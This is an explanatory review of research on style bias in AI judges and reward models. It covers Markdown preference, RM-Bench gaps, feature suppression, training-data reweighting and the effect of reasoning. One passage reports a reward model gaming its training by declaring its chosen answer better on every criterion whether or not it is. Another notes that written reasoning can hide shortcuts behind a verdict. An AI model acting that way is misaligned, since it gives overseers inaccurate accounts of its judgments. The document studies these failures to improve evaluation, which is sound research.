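A judge's reluctance to declare ties could make a slight preference look large. On another set of answers, Gemini Pro declared ties in only 3% of comparisons, whereas 24% of human verdicts were ties. This can't be the whole explanation, since Claude declared ties as often as people did on that set and still strongly preferred Markdown.

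Soumik's results on LLMBar, another public benchmark, also suggest caution in assuming that a judge with a strong preference for Markdown is easier to mislead. In each LLMBar pair, one answer is clearly better and the other has some superficial appeal. Gemini Pro, which had the strongest preference for Markdown, chose the better answer 83.5% of the time, compared with 73.4% for GPT-4o, which had the weakest. However, LLMBar doesn't test formatting specifically.

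### Changing the instructions

Soumik compared nine ways of prompting the judges or combining their verdicts. Asking them to reason step by step before giving a verdict reduced their preference for Markdown the most, from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude. It also raised Claude's accuracy on LLMBar from 74% to 87%.

Judging each pair in both orders, and declaring a tie if the verdicts disagreed, barely affected the preference for Markdown. This makes sense, because a judge that favours Markdown will choose it in either position. Combining both orders with reasoning and a list of criteria raised Claude's agreement with humans on general chatbot answers from 58.0% to 69.5%, but it also slightly increased Claude's preference for Markdown, to 0.73.

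Soumik recommends giving both answers the same formatting before judging them, or telling judges to ignore formatting, but tested neither. Yin and colleagues tried warning judges about formatting, which slightly lowered accuracy. Uniform formatting seems more promising because the judge would have no difference in formatting to respond to, although a table or a block of code may lose some of its meaning in plain prose.

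### Suppressing the response to Markdown

Developers with access to a reward model's internal calculations can try to remove its response to formatting directly. For *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) started with 500 pairs written by GPT-4.1 mini, each meant to contain a Markdown version and the same text without the markup. An automatic check confirmed that no formatting marks remained in the plain versions, and a manual check of 50 pairs found no change in content. The two versions in each pair are much closer to identical than those in RM-Bench.

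Sun and colleagues then used a sparse autoencoder, a network that translates a model's hidden state into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at any time. For each feature j, they measured how much more active it was when the reward model read Markdown than when it read plain text, and calculated

score of feature j = average difference / (variance of the difference + a small constant)

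after putting both quantities on a scale from 0 to 1. A high score means that the feature responds to Markdown both strongly and consistently. They set the ten highest-scoring features to zero while the reward model graded answers, then converted the list back into a hidden state. Most of the leading candidates were in the second to fourth layers of the model, where it processes the surface of a text more than its meaning.

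Across six reward models, this method raised accuracy on RM-Bench's Hard pairs by an average of 7.3 points without retraining. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites results for Skywork-Reward 8B, whose accuracy rose 9.2 points on Hard pairs but fell 5.0 on Easy pairs and 0.8 on Normal pairs. If the model started from the 46.6% on Hard pairs that Liu and colleagues reported, it would reach about 56%, still far below its accuracy of about 74% when the styles match. Much of the remaining gap may come from length, which the method did not target.

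If Markdown made errors harder for the reward model to detect, suppressing the model's response to Markdown should have improved accuracy when both answers were in Markdown. Accuracy on Normal pairs did not rise, which fits the view that these models detect errors but give formatting more weight. The test is weak, however, because only one of the three Normal pairings uses Markdown, so a 3-point gain there would raise the average by only 1 point. Converting the hidden state back and forth may also have lowered accuracy somewhat.

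### Training a reward model to ignore style

Wang and colleagues changed the training data instead. They cite earlier research showing that people or models chose the longer answer in 56% to 63% of pairs in public preference datasets, and that reward models amplify this mild imbalance.

They first trained a reward model, based on Google's Gemma 2 9B, on about 75,000 preference pairs. They then made many small random changes to its internal weights and tracked two things: how badly the altered models did on each training pair, and how badly they did on RM-Bench's Easy, Normal and Hard pairs. If the errors on a training pair and on the Hard pairs rise and fall together, giving that training pair more influence should improve Hard accuracy. Wang and colleagues used these relationships to calculate a new weight for every pair:

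weight of pair j = 1 + α × s_j

Here s_j is positive if the pair pushes the model in the desired direction and negative if it pushes the other way, and α sets the strength of the correction. When a pair's weight fell below zero, they swapped its preferred and rejected answers. They then retrained the reward model with the new weights.

They tried a simple correction, meant to lower Easy accuracy and raise Hard accuracy across the whole benchmark, and a detailed correction with separate aims for five subjects. The figures are averages over five training runs.

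| Training | Easy, all | Normal, all | Hard, all | Easy, chat | Normal, chat | Hard, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 90.5% | 73.2% | 29.9% |
| Simple correction | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 65.5% | 74.3% | 65.9% |
| Detailed correction | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 88.5% | 77.7% | 42.0% |

In the chat part, the simple correction removed the reward model's average preference for elaborate answers, since Easy and Hard accuracy became almost equal. By the earlier formulas, the weight of style fell from 0.92 to about zero. The weight of correctness stayed at about 0.40, so the model did not get better at recognising planted errors. It still chose the wrong answer in about a third of the style-conflict pairs, compared with about a quarter of the same-style pairs.

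The detailed correction removed less of the preference for style than the simple one, but it raised Normal accuracy in chat by 4.5 points, which looks like a real improvement in telling correct answers from wrong ones. However, Wang and colleagues used RM-Bench both to calculate the corrections and to test them, so the gain may partly reflect a better fit to this benchmark. On RewardBench 2, which they did not use to calculate the corrections, accuracy fell by 4.3 points with the detailed correction and 1.4 with the simple one.

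The simple correction changed the code results by less than a point, but it made the model much worse at judging harmless requests that sound dangerous, where Easy accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. Wang and colleagues traced most of this drop to 2,112 training pairs in which people or models had preferred a full answer to a short refusal. The correction had cut the average weight of these pairs to 0.27, even though the longer answer was usually better. Restoring their weights to 1 reduced the drop from 44 points to 13 and kept the whole gain on Hard pairs.

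The simple correction may have done little about formatting. It tended to give less weight to pairs in which the preferred answer was longer. It also seemed to give less weight to pairs in which the preferred answer had more bullet points, numbered lists or headings, but these relationships almost vanished among pairs of similar length. But a correction based on length alone did much worse, so the method was responding to more than word count.

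Calculating the weights took about 2,000 hours on high-end processors. Developers can reuse the weights for related models. Doing so raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points for a smaller Gemma 2 model and 13.6 points for a larger one. For Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the gain was only 2.8 points, with a standard error of 1.6, so it could be due to chance.

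## Do stronger judge models close the gap?

Most of the reward models that did badly on RM-Bench's style-conflict pairs date from 2024. A judge could be stronger because it is larger, newer or more knowledgeable, or because it is a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before giving its verdict. A recent model usually has several of these advantages, so the most useful comparisons change only one.

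A stronger judge narrows the gap only if its accuracy on Hard pairs, where style favours the wrong answer, moves closer to its accuracy on Normal pairs, where both answers have the same style. Overall accuracy can rise while the gap widens. In *AdaJudge*, Miao, Liang and Du (2026) gave a small reward model based on Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini a more flexible way of turning a text into a score. Its overall accuracy on RM-Bench rose from 58.0% to 59.8%, but its accuracy on Hard pairs fell from 34.7% to 21.1%, and the gap between Normal and Hard grew from 25.5 to 44.9 percentage points.

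### RM-Bench results from 2025 and 2026

Two papers collect most of the published results. *Think Twice* (Jiao, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) introduces BR-RM, a judge that picks out the most important criteria and then rereads both answers with those in mind. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces F/S-RM, which can judge immediately or reason first. A scalar reward model, the traditional kind, gives each answer a numerical score without writing anything. The chat column averages all nine style pairings.

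| Judge | Reported by | Chat | Normal | Hard | Normal − Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Scalar reward models** | | | | | |
| INF-ORM 70B | Jiao and colleagues, 2025 | 66.3% | 76.1% | 44.8% | 31.3 |
| Qwen3 8B, standard scoring | Miao and colleagues, 2026 | 63.0% | 73.9% | 34.8% | 39.1 |
| Qwen3 8B with AdaJudge | Miao and colleagues, 2026 | 66.9% | 76.8% | 43.0% | 33.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B | Wu and colleagues, 2026 | – | only an average, 82.6% | – | unknown |
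| **General models of 2024** | | | | | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Jiao and colleagues, 2025 | 62.5% | 63.4% | 45.9% | 17.5 |
| GPT-4o | Jiao and colleagues, 2025 | 67.2% | 75.6% | 58.7% | 16.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Jiao and colleagues, 2025 | 71.6% | 77.6% | 64.7% | 12.9 |
| **Judges that write out their reasoning** | | | | | |
| DeepSeek-GRM 27B | Jiao and colleagues, 2025 | 72.4% | 76.5% | 57.0% | 19.5 |
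| RM-R1 32B (Qwen) | Jiao and colleagues, 2025 | 75.3% | 80.5% | 70.4% | 10.1 |
| RRM 32B | Jiao and colleagues, 2025 | 73.7% | 85.3% | 76.3% | 9.0 |
| BR-RM 14B | Jiao and colleagues, 2025 | 77.3% | 88.1% | 77.6% | 10.5 |
| EvalPlanner 70B | Jiao and colleagues, 2025 | – | 80.8% | 84.3% | −3.5 |
| F/S-RM 8B, reasoning | Wu and colleagues, 2026 | 83.9% | 87.8% | 87.4% | 0.4 |
| J1 70B | Jiao and colleagues, 2025 | – | only an average, 82.7% | – | unknown |
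| **Scalar model that passes doubtful cases to a reasoning model** | | | | | |
| Uncertainty-Router 8B | Wu and colleagues, 2026 | 73.2% | 86.9% | 65.3% | 21.6 |

A judge's average score doesn't show whether it closes the gap between Normal and Hard pairs. EvalPlanner and Uncertainty-Router both average about 82%, but EvalPlanner does slightly better on Hard pairs than on Normal ones, while Uncertainty-Router does 21.6 points worse. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives results by subject but not by difficulty, so its judge's gap is unknown.

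Judges that write out their reasoning mostly have a smaller gap than scalar reward models, and some have none. But the two groups also differ in their underlying models and training data. Papers can also report different gaps for the same model. Skywork's 27-billion-parameter reward model has a gap of 14.3 points in Jiao and colleagues' table and 25.4 in Miao and colleagues', perhaps because the two teams tested different versions.

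The general models in these tables all date from 2024, so the tables don't cover the frontier models of 2026. They also don't give any of the reasoning judges separate Normal and Hard figures for chat, the only part with planted errors, so those judges' small gaps could come mostly from maths, code and safety.

### Larger judges

Miao and colleagues trained reward models of two sizes from Alibaba's Qwen3 family on the same 40,500 preference pairs. RM-R1 comes in three sizes. The last two columns below give the weights of correctness and style, calculated from Easy and Hard accuracy as before. These weights account for how a gap in percentage points shrinks as accuracy approaches 100%.

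| Judge | Parameters | Normal − Hard | Weight of correctness | Weight of style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, standard scoring | 4 billion | 39.3 | 0.57 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3, standard scoring | 8 billion | 39.1 | 0.55 | 0.94 |
| RM-R1 (Qwen) | 7 billion | 12.0 | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| RM-R1 (Qwen) | 14 billion | 8.7 | 0.71 | 0.22 |
| RM-R1 (Qwen) | 32 billion | 10.1 | 0.82 | 0.28 |

Doubling the size of the scalar model changed almost nothing. The largest RM-R1 model gave correctness much more weight than the smallest did, but both gave style the same weight. The largest model resembles the hypothetical experts who know more than the crowd but are swayed just as much by style. These figures are averages over four subjects, so they are only a rough guide to any one subject.

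Wang and colleagues, by contrast, cut a reward model's gap from 28.2 points to 12.5 by reweighting its training data, while its overall accuracy stayed almost the same. A judge can therefore become less swayed by style without becoming stronger.

### Turning reasoning on and off

F/S-RM gives the cleanest comparison because the same model can run with or without reasoning. With reasoning off, it takes both answers as input and immediately outputs the letter of the one it rates higher.

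| F/S-RM | Chat | Maths | Code | Safety | Normal − Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, reasoning off | 75.8% | 73.1% | 61.8% | 92.1% | −1.7 |
| 4B, reasoning on | 76.6% | 87.2% | 65.9% | 93.4% | −0.5 |
| 8B, reasoning off | 82.7% | 75.7% | 64.9% | 93.1% | −1.4 |
| 8B, reasoning on | 83.9% | 89.4% | 75.8% | 94.5% | 0.4 |

Reasoning made the judge more accurate, but it can't have closed the gap, which was already absent without reasoning. F/S-RM starts from the same Qwen3 models as Miao and colleagues' reward models, which have gaps of 39 points. But it was trained on different preference pairs, and it compares the two answers side by side instead of scoring each alone. Either difference could explain why it has no gap. The figures may not be fully comparable with those from other papers. Wu and colleagues' breakdown covers 7,962 comparisons, which is not a multiple of nine, so they probably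 did not use all nine style pairings for every question.

Reasoning raised accuracy by about 14 points in maths but only about 1 point in chat. Going from 4 to 8 billion parameters raised chat accuracy by 7 points. This may be because a judge can work out the answer to a maths problem but has to already know whether the human knee has a "middle cruciate ligament". Larger models usually know more facts.

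Results were similar on JudgeBench, a public benchmark of difficult pairs in which one answer is objectively correct. Turning reasoning on lowered the smaller F/S-RM's accuracy on knowledge questions from 63.6% to 58.0% and left the larger one's about the same (62.6% to 61.9%). Both improved a lot on reasoning questions. Wu and colleagues also list results for o3-mini, an OpenAI model from early 2025 that can reason for a shorter or longer time. Going from low to high effort raised its accuracy from 69.4% to 89.8% on reasoning questions but only from 63.0% to 67.5% on knowledge questions.

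Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, tested whether reasoning makes judges less swayed by length. They used Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off, and had another model lengthen the worse answer in each pair. On the hardest chat questions, the 4-billion-parameter judge gave a consistent verdict 59.5% of the time without reasoning and 71.9% with it. When they added an irrelevant sentence, such as one about an assistant volunteering at an animal shelter, reasoning raised consistency from 84.1% to 89.1%. Part of the improvement with longer answers may come from reasoning making verdicts more consistent in general, but length still affected the reasoning judge far more than an irrelevant sentence did.

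### Reasoning models and false authority

*Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2025) compared two reasoning models with ordinary models from the same families. The judges answered ten-option multiple-choice questions, first as written and then with an added statement that lent false authority to a wrong option. The table shows how accuracy changed.

| Subject | DeepSeek-V3 (ordinary) | DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | Llama 3.3 70B (ordinary) | R1-distilled Llama 70B (reasoning) |
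|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 60% → 33% | 94% → 91% | 41% → 29% | 57% → 38% |
| Chemistry | 51% → 20% | 91% → 78% | 40% → 20% | 40% → 38% |
| History | 67% → 49% | 69% → 52% | 69% → 52% | 61% → 29% |
| Psychology | 78% → 66% | 82% → 70% | 76% → 70% | 71% → 45% |

DeepSeek-R1 was much better than V3 at maths and lost only 3 points there, while V3 lost 27. In history, where the two started out about equally accurate, R1 lost 17 points and V3 lost 18. In psychology, both lost 12. Reasoning therefore seems to have protected R1 mainly where it could work out the answer itself. The smaller reasoning model did worse than its non-reasoning counterpart in both history and psychology.

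A false authority adds misleading evidence as well as polish, so these losses don't measure the effect of style alone. The figures are also noisy. Before any manipulation, the R1-distilled model answered 57% of the maths questions correctly in this experiment but 37% in another of the paper's experiments.

Reasoning models may also be swayed by phrases that contain no evidence but resemble the reasoning they learned to produce. Wang, Lou and colleagues report that inserting a phrase such as "wait, let me think about it" between two options made these judges favour the later one.

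### Checking claims or justifying a first impression

Reasoning could help a judge catch an error by making it recall facts it would not otherwise use. Before comparing the two pasta answers, a judge might write down that water boils at about 70 °C on Everest and then notice that one answer gives 85 °C. This would help with errors like the one in the Moses question.

A judge could also pick the more polished answer first and then write reasons for choosing it. Chen, Zhao and colleagues found signs of this in a reward model that compares answers on several criteria before choosing one. When they rewarded it only for the correct final choice, its final accuracy rose from 72.8% to 74.9%, but its accuracy on the individual criteria fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. A model trained this way can get the full reward by choosing the right answer and declaring it better on every criterion, whether or not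 it is. When they also rewarded accurate judgments on each criterion and guided the model towards better criteria, final accuracy rose to 76.7% and accuracy on the criteria to 65.8%. They used another language model to turn human feedback into reference judgments, so these figures are approximate.

Written reasons may therefore not reveal what influenced a verdict. *The Silent Judge* (2025) found that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose an answer more often when it was labeled as new, with the rest of the prompt unchanged. The paper warns that step-by-step explanations can hide such shortcuts.

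Longer reasoning can also change a judge's correct verdict to a wrong one. On RM-Bench, reasoning corrected 952 of the 8-billion-parameter F/S-RM's immediate verdicts but reversed 331 that had been right. Jiao and colleagues found that two rounds of analysis worked best for BR-RM and that accuracy fell with three or four. They suspect that with repeated checking the model starts to report errors that aren't there. BR-RM spends more than 70% of its analysis of chat answers on factual accuracy and logic, while RRM spreads its analysis more widely. BR-RM is somewhat more accurate than RRM in chat, but its overall gap between Normal and Hard pairs is no smaller.

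### Why a smaller gap can mislead

RM-Bench has been public since 2024, so later models may have been trained on its questions and answers. A judge that has memorized the correct answer can choose it without checking the facts or relying on style. Contamination could therefore raise accuracy and close the gap, just as better judgment would. Questions written after a model's release would avoid this problem.

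A public benchmark can also contain clues to the right answer. Wu and colleagues describe one in RewardBench, which Jayarao and colleagues used. In its maths questions, the correct solution often puts the result in a box, while the wrong one puts it after the heading "# Answer". A judge could score well on these questions by looking at the layout, so Jayarao and colleagues' maths results may be inflated.

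A different problem is that when a judge's scores are near-perfect, the gap can be small even if style sways the judge a great deal, as with the hypothetical experts who caught 98% of the errors in plain answers. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the right answer in 99% of Yin and colleagues' confidence pairs, which left hardly any room to measure an effect. *One Bias After Another* (2026) avoids this by testing recent reward models on datasets where their scores are not yet near-perfect.

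Planted errors can also be too easy. A model that knows the anatomy of the knee can reject a "middle cruciate ligament" however well the answer reads. As models learn more facts, they will catch more such errors without becoming any less responsive to style. Suppose a judge always picks the right answer when it knows the relevant fact. When it doesn't, it guesses between answers in the same style, and picks the plainer of two answers in different styles with probability p. If K is the share of facts it knows, then

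same-style accuracy = K + (1 − K) × 0.5

style-conflict accuracy = K + (1 − K) × p

gap = (1 − K) × (0.5 − p)

| Hypothetical judge | Facts known (K) | Picks the plainer answer when it doesn't know (p) | Same-style accuracy | Style-conflict accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older judge | 60% | 10% | 80% | 64% | 16 points |
| More knowledgeable, equally swayed | 90% | 10% | 95% | 91% | 4 points |
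| Equally knowledgeable, less swayed | 60% | 40% | 80% | 76% | 4 points |

The last two judges have the same gap for different reasons. The more knowledgeable one would do badly on errors about facts it hasn't learned, and those may be common in practice. A language model is likely to make mistakes where its knowledge is weak, and a judge with similar training may have the same weaknesses. A judge that lacks the relevant fact has only presentation to go on, so preferring the more polished answer may be reasonable, but it makes the judge easy to mislead.

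### Matching questions by what the judge knows

An experimenter can tell the two kinds of improvement apart by first testing which facts each judge can state correctly without seeing the answers it will grade. For the pasta answer, the test question would be "At what temperature does water boil at the summit of Mount Everest?" The question should be open-ended, since a judge would get half of a set of yes/no questions right by guessing. Asking it several times, with different wording and in a fresh session each time, would separate reliable recall from lucky guesses. If the judge will be allowed to reason before grading, it should also be allowed to reason before answering the test question.

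The experimenter then has the judge grade the plain and polished versions of the right and wrong answers, again in fresh sessions, and calculates the detection gap separately for known and unknown facts. A gap on known facts means polish either stops the judge from applying the fact or outweighs the error in its grade. A gap on unknown facts means the judge treats polish as evidence that an answer is correct. The experimenter also needs the false alarm rates, because the judge may accept every answer about an unknown fact.

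Comparisons between an older and a newer judge should use facts that both have learned and, separately, facts that neither has learned. If each judge is tested on everything it has learned, the newer one's set will include more obscure facts, which it may recall less easily while evaluating a long answer.

Facts that a strong judge hasn't learned will be hard to find in existing benchmarks. RM-Bench lists 129 chat questions. If a judge has learned the facts behind 90% of them, only about 13 questions remain, which is too few to measure anything but a very large gap. The experimenter could instead use unpublished records or events after the judge's training ended.

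Another approach is to give the judge the missing fact. If the gap on unknown facts disappears when the prompt includes the correct boiling point, lack of knowledge was probably the cause. Jayarao and colleagues similarly gave judges a reference answer written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Among judges without reasoning, accuracy on the hardest chat questions rose from 60.1% to 70.3% for the 4-billion-parameter model, but only from 44.5% to 45.8% for the 0.6-billion-parameter one. They did not vary style in that test, so it does not show whether the reference also made the judges less responsive to polish.
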